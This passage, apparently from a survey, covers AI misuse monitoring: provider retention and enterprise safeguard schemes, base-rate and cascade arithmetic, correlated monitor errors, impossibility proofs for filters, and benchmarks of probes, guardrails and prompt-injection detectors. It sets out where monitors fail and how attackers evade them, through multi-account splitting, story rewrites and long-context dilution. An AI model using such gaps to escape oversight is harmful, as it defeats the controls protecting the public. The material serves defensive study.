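1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details.
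2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A program sorts the embeddings into clusters by a method called k-means. It starts with k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A language model reads samples from each cluster and gives it a title and description.
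5. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start at "writing for the web" and work down to "hotel reviews".

Clusters with too few users disappear before an analyst gets to them, because a description of a tiny group might identify somebody.

A classifier has little reason to flag any one of 600 requests for a friendly hotel review, each about a different hotel. But an analyst who sees them grouped in a cluster might notice that all 600 came from 40 accounts opened in the same week, and that every one asks for "one small complaint, so it sounds real". Analysts can also compare clusters with the classifiers' flags. A cluster about fake invoices with hardly any flags suggests that the classifiers are missing misuse, while a cluster of fantasy gamers with hundreds of flags suggests false alarms.

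Clustering is good at finding things that many people do, but a lone attacker with an unusual project may end up in a large, unremarkable cluster or in a tiny one that the privacy rule removes. The summaries can also mislead, since the summary of a request for a toxin disguised as a recipe may well be "user wanted a recipe". An operator that wants to ban anyone also needs to trace clusters back to accounts, which gives up some of the privacy the clusters were meant to provide.

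Anthropic uses layered summaries to monitor agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then reviews an account's summaries together for worrying patterns. Because this review covers one account at a time, it doesn't depend on many people doing the same thing.

### Linked accounts, stolen keys and copying

People who expect limits on each account tend to open many accounts. An operator can find these by linking any two accounts that share a payment card, phone number, device or network address, or that send nearly identical prompts. Accounts linked directly or through other accounts may have a single owner.

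Some of these links are much stronger evidence than others. Ten accounts that share a payment card probably belong to the same person or group, but 8,000 accounts that share a university's network address probably belong to 8,000 students. One remedy is to weight each link by ln(N/n), where N is the total number of accounts and n is the number that share the feature. With a million accounts, the card scores 11.5 and the university address 4.8. If every link counted equally, two strangers who used the same café's Wi-Fi could have their groups of accounts merged, and a ban would hit both groups.

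With stolen credentials, the operator looks for signs that the owner and the current user are different people:

- Somebody logs in from Copenhagen at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:40.
- A key that one server has always used turns up on thirty networks.
- An account that has summarised contracts for a year starts asking how to scan other companies' systems.

Any of these can be innocent, since people use VPNs, move to new servers and hire security staff. Two or three in the same afternoon are more suspicious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company had found over the previous months involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

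Someone copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, wants broad coverage, so their questions span many subjects, often using one template with only the noun changed. Many ask for worked reasoning, which is more useful as training data than a bare answer. Unlike a person, a collection script runs day and night and doesn't ask follow-up questions. If the copier spreads 100,000 questions a day over 500 accounts, each account sends only 200, which legitimate users may also send. But traffic from the 500 accounts may rise and fall together, and if the operator bans twenty of them, the others may take over their work within minutes. A company testing a model on a benchmark or labelling a large product catalogue can produce much the same pattern, so the pattern is a reason to investigate, not proof of distillation. If an attacker splits the work between two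 providers, each sees only part of the pattern.

### The 30-day rule

Account baselines need very little storage because they record only times, counts and places, not the text itself. An operator can also store its monitors' results. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it could count an account's flags. But the hotel reviews and an attack disguised as routine research raise no flags, so an operator can find them later only if someone has kept the text.

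On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of every prompt and response, on every platform, for Claude Fable 5 and future models of similar ability. The requirement also covered the restricted Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models but had to give it up to use the new ones.

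The rule came with restrictions on Anthropic's staff, who by default can't read the stored conversations. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes each conversation after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Customers objected anyway. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Forrester added that the 30 days matched a White House order, though that order covers sharing new models with the government, not customers' conversations. Microsoft temporarily stopped its employees from using Fable 5 because it was concerned they might expose customer data or company details, according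 to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test depends on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model.

That last case comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The article also quotes a risk report that Anthropic published in August, in which Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that the company could lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

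In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software examines related conversations together, while the text stays on the customer's servers or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer gets the full alert. The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report by law, so it keeps flagged images for people to review. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported plans for a wider rollout and a technical paper in September.

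### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after working on it with more than 100 customers. The system keeps the 30-day record but lets customers store it in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

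The public beta opened on November 23. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The file contains no prompts or responses, and customers can feed it into the software they already use to collect security alerts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards, so the data never leave its environment.

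Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it for forty small tasks over three days, none of which the real-time classifiers block. The software compares the tasks, finds that together they amount to preparations for a break-in, and writes a Safety Case. The bank's security team then opens the transcripts in the bank's own storage, sees that the key belongs to a developer who was on holiday, and cancels it. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi (2026) adds that the customer's team reports its findings to Anthropic.

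### Who can read the record

DeepLearning.AI's article, written before the beta, contains the fullest privacy objection to both companies' plans. A promise that employees can't see conversations doesn't extend to the provider's systems, because its software has to decrypt and read the conversations wherever they are. Neither company had published the criteria its software uses to judge something unsafe. Under the June rule, Anthropic also decides what to flag, may keep flagged material for up to two years, and can let its reviewers read it.

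Thieves can also steal stored records, and courts can demand them. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. Neither provider had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the AI company, and neither had published an independent audit of its design.

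Anthropic replies that retention is necessary because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and software that checks each exchange and immediately discards it can't connect them. Pogorelec mentions one operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic also says it does not want to train on the data and has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Finally, it points to the design of the new system. Once the conversations are in the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies. Their staff can't review the content, and nobody uses it to train models or classifiers.

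This addresses much of the complaint about who holds the data and which people may look at it. It satisfied at least some demanding customers. Eight members of a risk group for the largest US banks helped work out who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look. But the provider's software still reads everything, and customers mostly have to trust the provider's account of what that software does.

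Two techniques may let a customer verify that the software reading its conversations is the version an auditor inspected. Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, proposes both in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They are confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed part of its memory, and remote attestation, in which the hardware produces signed evidence of exactly which program is running. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. This is a difficulty for misuse monitors because they need frequent updates, and each new version would need checking again.

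Customer control also has a drawback for detection. Anthropic's reviewers could open a flagged conversation themselves under the June rule, but the new system makes them depend on the customer's staff to review it. That makes sense when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them and knows its own people. It works poorly if the customer is misusing the model, since the flags then go to the culprit. OpenAI's plan leaves the provider slightly better placed, because it can act on an alert's category and severity without reading any text. Both companies offer these systems only to customers they consider eligible, so the systems' effectiveness depends heavily on how well the companies choose those customers.

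## What arithmetic and theory say about rare events and filters

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right, falls as misuse becomes rarer, and a short formula shows by how much. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false-positive rate and b the base rate. Out of N conversations, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags a share r of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N:

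precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct. At three minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 500 hours.

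Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful conversations would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 8%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem in computer security, using a hypothetical small network that logs a million records a day. Two break-ins a day affect ten records each, so 20 of the million records show signs of an attack. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Several detectors in the published results Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher.

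Axelsson also worried about how people would respond to false alarms. Nobody had tested this experimentally in computer security, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. *The Future of Misuse Detection*, published in Communications of the ACM more than twenty years later, still lists too many false positives and false negatives among the field's problems.

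The result depends heavily on the base rate, which depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, takes about 8% of real user queries to be malicious. At that base rate, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 89%. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that if 8.1% of cases were rogue, about 60% of the alerts from a language-model judge watching for rogue agents, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, would be correct. If 1 case in 10,000 were rogue, about 1 in 600 of the same judge's alerts would be correct. A precision figure therefore means little without its base rate, which is why Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, gives a commercial filter's precision at several assumed rates.

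Rarity also makes it hard to find the harmful conversations that a monitor misses. In the example, the monitor leaves 989,911 conversations unflagged, and 10 of them are harmful. Someone who read a random 10,000 of these would most likely find no harmful ones, and might conclude that the monitor misses nothing.

### Adding a second stage

A cascade improves precision by checking the flags again. Suppose the second stage has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

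| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 85.5 | 200 | 30% |

About 286 flags remain, and reading them would take 14 hours instead of 500. But overall recall falls to 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, because both stages now have to flag a harmful conversation.

This works so well because each flag multiplies the odds of harm by r/f. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by 90 and the second by 47.5, which gives 4,275 to 9,999, or a 30% probability of harm.

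This calculation optimistically assumes that the stages err independently, so that the second stage is as accurate on conversations the first stage has flagged as on any others. The first stage's false alarms are harmless conversations that look harmful, such as the home brewer's question about yeast, and they may well fool the second stage too. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 2%, about 2,000 false flags would remain and precision would be only 4%. An operator therefore needs to measure the second stage's false-positive rate on conversations the first stage has flagged.

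Repeated flags on one account work in a similar way. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a persistent misuser, two independent flags from the first-stage monitor raise the chance of misuse to 45%, and three raise it to 99%. But a brewer who asks about yeast every week will also be flagged repeatedly, and those flags aren't independent. Waiting for more evidence also gives a real attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies such waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

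### When monitors make the same mistakes

Some systems run monitors side by side and block a request if any of them flags it, so a harmful request gets through only if every monitor misses it. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1%. Their false alarms add up, though, so false-positive rates of 1% and 2% combine to nearly 3%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether misses multiply like this, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both did so 5.2% of the time. A set of fixed rules paired with a judge missed 1.3%, much closer to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors.

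So a second judge may add much less protection than its accuracy suggests, and a different kind of monitor may add more. But fixed rules have to cover the right subject. They missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in a separate collection about cloud systems and similar topics, which they weren't written for. Yang also couldn't tell how far the judges shared a weakness and how far some cases were hard for everyone.

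*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. It also cites evidence that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that combining an input classifier with an output classifier won't help if neither can process the user's language, so miss rates measured in English may not hold for users in India.

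Yang's test didn't include anyone trying to fool the monitors. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), testing each monitor separately against a determined attacker doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker can use a different prompt against each one. In a real system, a single prompt has to get past all of them. Measuring how well the layers work together therefore requires an attack on the whole system.

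### False alarms over a long session

An agent may work for hours while a monitor checks every step. If each check of a harmless step has a probability f of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1%, this gives:

| Checks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

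If checks were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per check would interrupt nearly one in five harmless sessions of 200 checks. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a rate of about 0.005% per check. Real checks aren't independent, since successive steps often concern the same files or subject, so false alarms may cluster in fewer sessions. Independence is close to the worst case, because the chance of interrupting a harmless session can't exceed the number of checks times the rate per check, which is 20% for 200 checks at 0.1%.

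More checks also give the monitor more chances to catch an attack. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching each harmful step has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten, if its misses are independent. But catching a later step helps little if the first step does the damage.

One solution is to set the threshold for whole sessions. Alfano and colleagues divide each session into chunks and score the session by its highest-scoring chunk, measured against separate reference levels for the user's requests and the model's assistance. They then choose a threshold that keeps the share of harmless sessions flagged within a target. This limits false alarms directly, without assuming that the checks are independent. But the higher threshold will probably miss some harmful steps that a lower one would catch, and the limit on false alarms may not hold if live sessions are much longer than those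 used to set the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

How suspicious should a request be before a monitor flags it? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general answer based on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, C_false the cost of flagging a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

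p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Of 10,000 requests that each have a 2% chance, about 200 are harmful and 9,800 are harmless. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, blocking them all does 9,800 units of harm, while allowing them all does 200 × 99, or 19,800. Blocking them is therefore better, even though about 98% of the people who sent them did nothing wrong. Banks reason similarly when they refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

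This explains the safety margin Anthropic set for Fable 5, because a request that is probably harmless can still have a chance of harm above the threshold. The formula also shows why the response to a flag matters. If a fallback model gives innocent users a decent answer, a false alarm hurts them less than a refusal would, so a wider margin makes sense. The same reasoning supports a low threshold in the first stage of a cascade.

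The weak point is estimating the harm from each kind of error. Nobody can say with much confidence how much harm comes from missing a request for help with a biological weapon, partly because the person might fail anyway or find the information elsewhere. The two kinds of error also affect different people, since innocent users bear most of the harm from false alarms, while the victims of a missed attack may never have used the model.

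The rule also needs a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a live request a score of 0.99. If half of all live requests are harmful, the odds that this one is harmful are 99 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. Elkan proves the general form of this correction. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so it no longer holds if attackers disguise requests in ways that weren't in the training data.

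Many developers simply use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found this a poor choice for two common safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. Both had their best F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, at a threshold of around 0.1.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) considers two alternative thresholds. The first maximises recall minus the false-positive rate. When 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, this treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The second is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the classifier catches all of them. The classifier could still miss new harmful requests, and a single mislabelled example could set the threshold so low that it blocks far too much.

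An operator who can't quantify the costs can set a limit on errors instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to choose a threshold that keeps a given kind of error below a limit, either on average or with high probability.

### What the proofs rule out

Better thresholds and more stages reduce errors, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three mathematical arguments that no filter can eliminate them.

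The first concerns filters that judge programs by what they do. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then wipes a disk. The second program does harm only if P stops, so a perfect filter could work out whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

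The second argument does apply to texts of limited length. A text's meaning can depend on what its reader already knows, and a filter that sees only the output has no access to that knowledge. If a model can rewrite its answers in any way a user specifies, and the filter has to block every text that some user could turn back into something forbidden, it must block everything or nothing. Blocking every such text is a very strict standard, and real models don't follow every rewriting instruction perfectly. The result also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt as well as the response, or monitors that use the model's internal state.

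The third argument is that harmless answers from separate conversations can add up to something harmful. The user must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), distinguishes attackers who want a particular forbidden output from those who infer what they need from permitted outputs. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem and also use access controls and user monitoring.

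Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask what happens when a filter is weaker than the model it guards, as it usually is in practice. They prove that there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve.
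- The filter has no access to the model's internals.
- The filter has to let nearly all innocent prompts through, and these prompts are varied.
- The model is one that the proof constructs specially.

Roughly, detecting the harm takes more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues also construct a case in which no efficient output filter works, even one with more computing power than the model. In that case, the harm depends on facts about the world that neither the model nor the filter can check.

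They admit that their models behave in contrived ways, but reply that attacks that once looked contrived have later caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is a good reason not to promise perfect security, but it doesn't show that any model now on sale has the same weakness. The proof also doesn't cover activation probes, because they use the model's internals, so it leaves open whether they are secure.

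Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists only when some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. This result does not establish how often a filter errs in ordinary use, and the average error could be very small. They also show that perfect enforcement is possible for a fixed list of forbidden actions if the monitor can see and stop every action. In the invoice case, the list could include any payment to an unapproved account.

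### Raising an attacker's costs

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. If each attempt at misuse has a probability q of getting past it, an attacker needs 1/q attempts on average. The cascade above misses 14.5% of harmful conversations, so an attacker would need about seven attempts. If it missed only 1%, they would need 100. Each attempt takes time and may cost money, so some attackers will give up or go elsewhere.

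Failed attempts also leave evidence. If the provider bans an account at its first flag, the attacker has a 14.5% chance of succeeding before the ban. If it waits for the fifth flag, the chance rises to 54%. The protection a monitor gives can therefore depend heavily on how the provider responds to flags and how hard it is to open another account. These figures assume that q stays the same, but attackers can learn from their failures and become more likely to succeed on later attempts.

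Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage that remains despite a filter. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, each attacker has a probability σ of getting a forbidden output past the filter, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose 1 use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 10% of the time, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $10 per use. Reducing the success rate to 1% would lower that minimum to $1.

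This could help a lot against fraud or spam, where damage grows with the number of successes. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic and a determined group might make hundreds of attempts.

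## Tests on fixed datasets

The formulas for precision and for cascades all use a recall and a false-positive rate. Researchers usually measure these by collecting examples, labeling each one harmful or harmless, running the monitor on them and counting its mistakes. Because the examples stay the same, other researchers can repeat the test or try a different monitor on them.

The results depend heavily on which examples the researchers chose, where they set the threshold for flagging, and who labelled the examples. Any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

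### Finding harm in long inputs

Reflection AI, an AI developer, trained its Iris Cyber Probe to find misuse in long sessions with agents. This is the small recurrent network that Alfano and colleagues attached to Beam, the company's own model. For each token, the probe condenses 5,120 activations into 64 features and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers. Each number in the memory changes roughly like this:

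mₜ = (1 − zₜ) · mₜ₋₁ + zₜ · cₜ

Here cₜ is new content computed from the current token, and zₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it enters the memory. This update resembles the moving average that simpler probes use to smooth their scores, except that the probe computes new weights at every token instead of using a fixed one. In principle, it can keep information about a suspicious request in memory through pages of routine output.

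The team tested the probe on 6,282 sessions. About half came from deployment, a third from an automated attacker the company had built, and the rest from two outside suppliers. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk by working through a fixed set of policy questions. If it was unsure of an answer, it could follow both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict.

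For comparison, the team gave a written policy to Kimi K3, a large general-purpose language model, and asked it to score each chunk from 0 to 100. They set both monitors' thresholds on separate validation sessions, so that at most 5% of the harmless ones raised a flag. On the test sessions, the results were:

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
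| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe was much better than Kimi K3 at finding harmful chunks, but only slightly better at identifying which sessions to investigate. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, mostly in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. Some of those flags may have been right, because many of the chunks appeared harmful when the team looked at them. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless sessions instead of 5%, the probe had a clearer lead on whole sessions too, catching 80.2% of the harmful ones against Kimi K3's 64.9%.

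Finding the right chunk matters most when the system has to prevent harm, because a flag raised after a command to wipe a database is of little use. At the 5% setting, the probe first flagged 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions only after the first harmful chunk, and it never flagged another 168.

A single prompt can also be very long, for instance when a programmer pastes in several whole projects. Kramár and colleagues tested how well Google's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash work on such prompts. Security experts selected and labelled short requests (under 10,000 tokens) for help with cyberattacks. The team made long attacks by placing other harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

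Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The thresholds were also set on short prompts, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
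| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

These monitors perform similarly on short attacks. On long ones, the plain average misses nearly all attacks because the code tokens far outnumber those in the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the weights must add up to 1, so a huge amount of code can still outweigh the request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives many chances for a harmless one to score highly by accident.

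Google's selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This makes one odd token less likely to cause an alarm, while a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. But the probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

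### Small monitors and large models

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied how much detection an operator loses by using a small monitor instead of a large language model, using prompts about biological weapons. They trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack earlier classifiers.

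The team averaged recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% instead of choosing one threshold. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%. This favours monitors that work well at low false-positive rates.

A linear probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's computation, while adding almost none itself. Retraining only the last layer of the main model gave a monitor about as good as a separate classifier that used 25%. The probe and the one-layer monitor also worked well as first stages of a cascade, which cut the cost of using the full-size classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. (Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, so these savings are illustrative.)

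The one-layer monitor had looked much worse on data similar to its training examples. Its errors there were like those of far smaller classifiers, which did much worse on the unfamiliar test prompts. A developer who compared the monitors only on familiar data might have rejected one of the best.

Google also tested a cascade, in which a probe passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the computation. The error bars were wide, so the cascade may not be more accurate.

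Companies also sell ready-made monitors, usually called guardrails. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these with general language models that were told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Mariaccia and Segerie work at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The dataset had 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions wrapped in jailbreaks. GPT-4 made the first labels, and people checked the borderline and harmful ones.

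| Monitor | Direct harmful requests flagged | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

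(The paper's summary table appears to have the first two headings the wrong way round, since its breakdown by type of harm gives LLM Guard almost no detections on direct requests.)

LLM Guard detected four in five jailbreaks but almost no harmful requests made without one. According to a blog post on the same work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, some products flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These products seem to respond to the format of a jailbreak rather than to whether the request is harmful.

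This is a little unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which specialise in jailbreaks and prompt injection. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it helped to label the data. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not help to label the data, still beat Lakera Guard on all three measures. The tests date from January and February 2025 and cover neither newer versions of the products nor the monitors that large AI providers run themselves.

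The team also found that models often answered questions they had themselves classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such questions, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate check can therefore help even if the monitor is the same model that writes the answers, although it roughly doubles the computation.

For the later Reflection AI results, Alfano and colleagues tested three general language models and a probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless isolated requests about cybersecurity. All three models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. In long agent sessions, the probe did better. It had been trained on more than a million labelled chunks from such sessions, so a small monitor can apparently outperform a much larger model on material similar to its training data.

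### False alarms on harmless text

The harmless examples in a test set matter as much as the harmful ones, and a good test includes some that look suspicious. A monitor that can tell bomb-making instructions from cake recipes may still flag a chemistry lesson.

Tuzhykov tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial filter for harmful messages, on 2,332 synthetic messages about six subjects, including payment fraud, romance scams, gambling and bullying. About half were harmless, such as a genuine warning from a bank or a scam message with the demand for money removed. A message counted as flagged if the filter recommended some action, such as review by a moderator.

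In English, the filter flagged 88.6% of harmful messages and 1.3% of harmless ones. The false alarms all fell in three of the six categories. If 1% of a platform's messages were harmful, 18% to 36% of the filter's flags in those categories would be correct. In the other three, the filter flagged no harmless messages, but the test included only 115 to 118 of them per category, so the result is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. At that rate, and with 1% of messages harmful, only about one flag in five would be correct.

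These estimates are probably pessimistic for everyday chat, because the harmless messages were unusually hard to classify. The filter flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, which a platform would also want to know about. Tuzhykov didn't use the filter's special settings for such reports. A firm engaged by the vendor paid for the study. The vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control.

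Harmless text is also a problem for prompt-injection detectors, which screen whatever an agent's tools return. Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, labelling the test text without relying on a language model's judgment. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for simulated tasks, such as booking travel or paying bills, without any attack. Liu then planted attacks in the same simulations and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version.

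At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from none to more than 90% of the harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to the message "Password updated." It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, one of two agent benchmarks in the study. A task usually involves several outputs, so these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu then set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false positives. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data contained 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu excluded the attacks PIGuard had trained on from the test, but the rest came from the same source and appeared in the same sort of text.

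Training on an attack's wording didn't seem to help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was new. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, in the form of short prompts. When Liu hid all 62 in product names on a simulated shopping site, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine.

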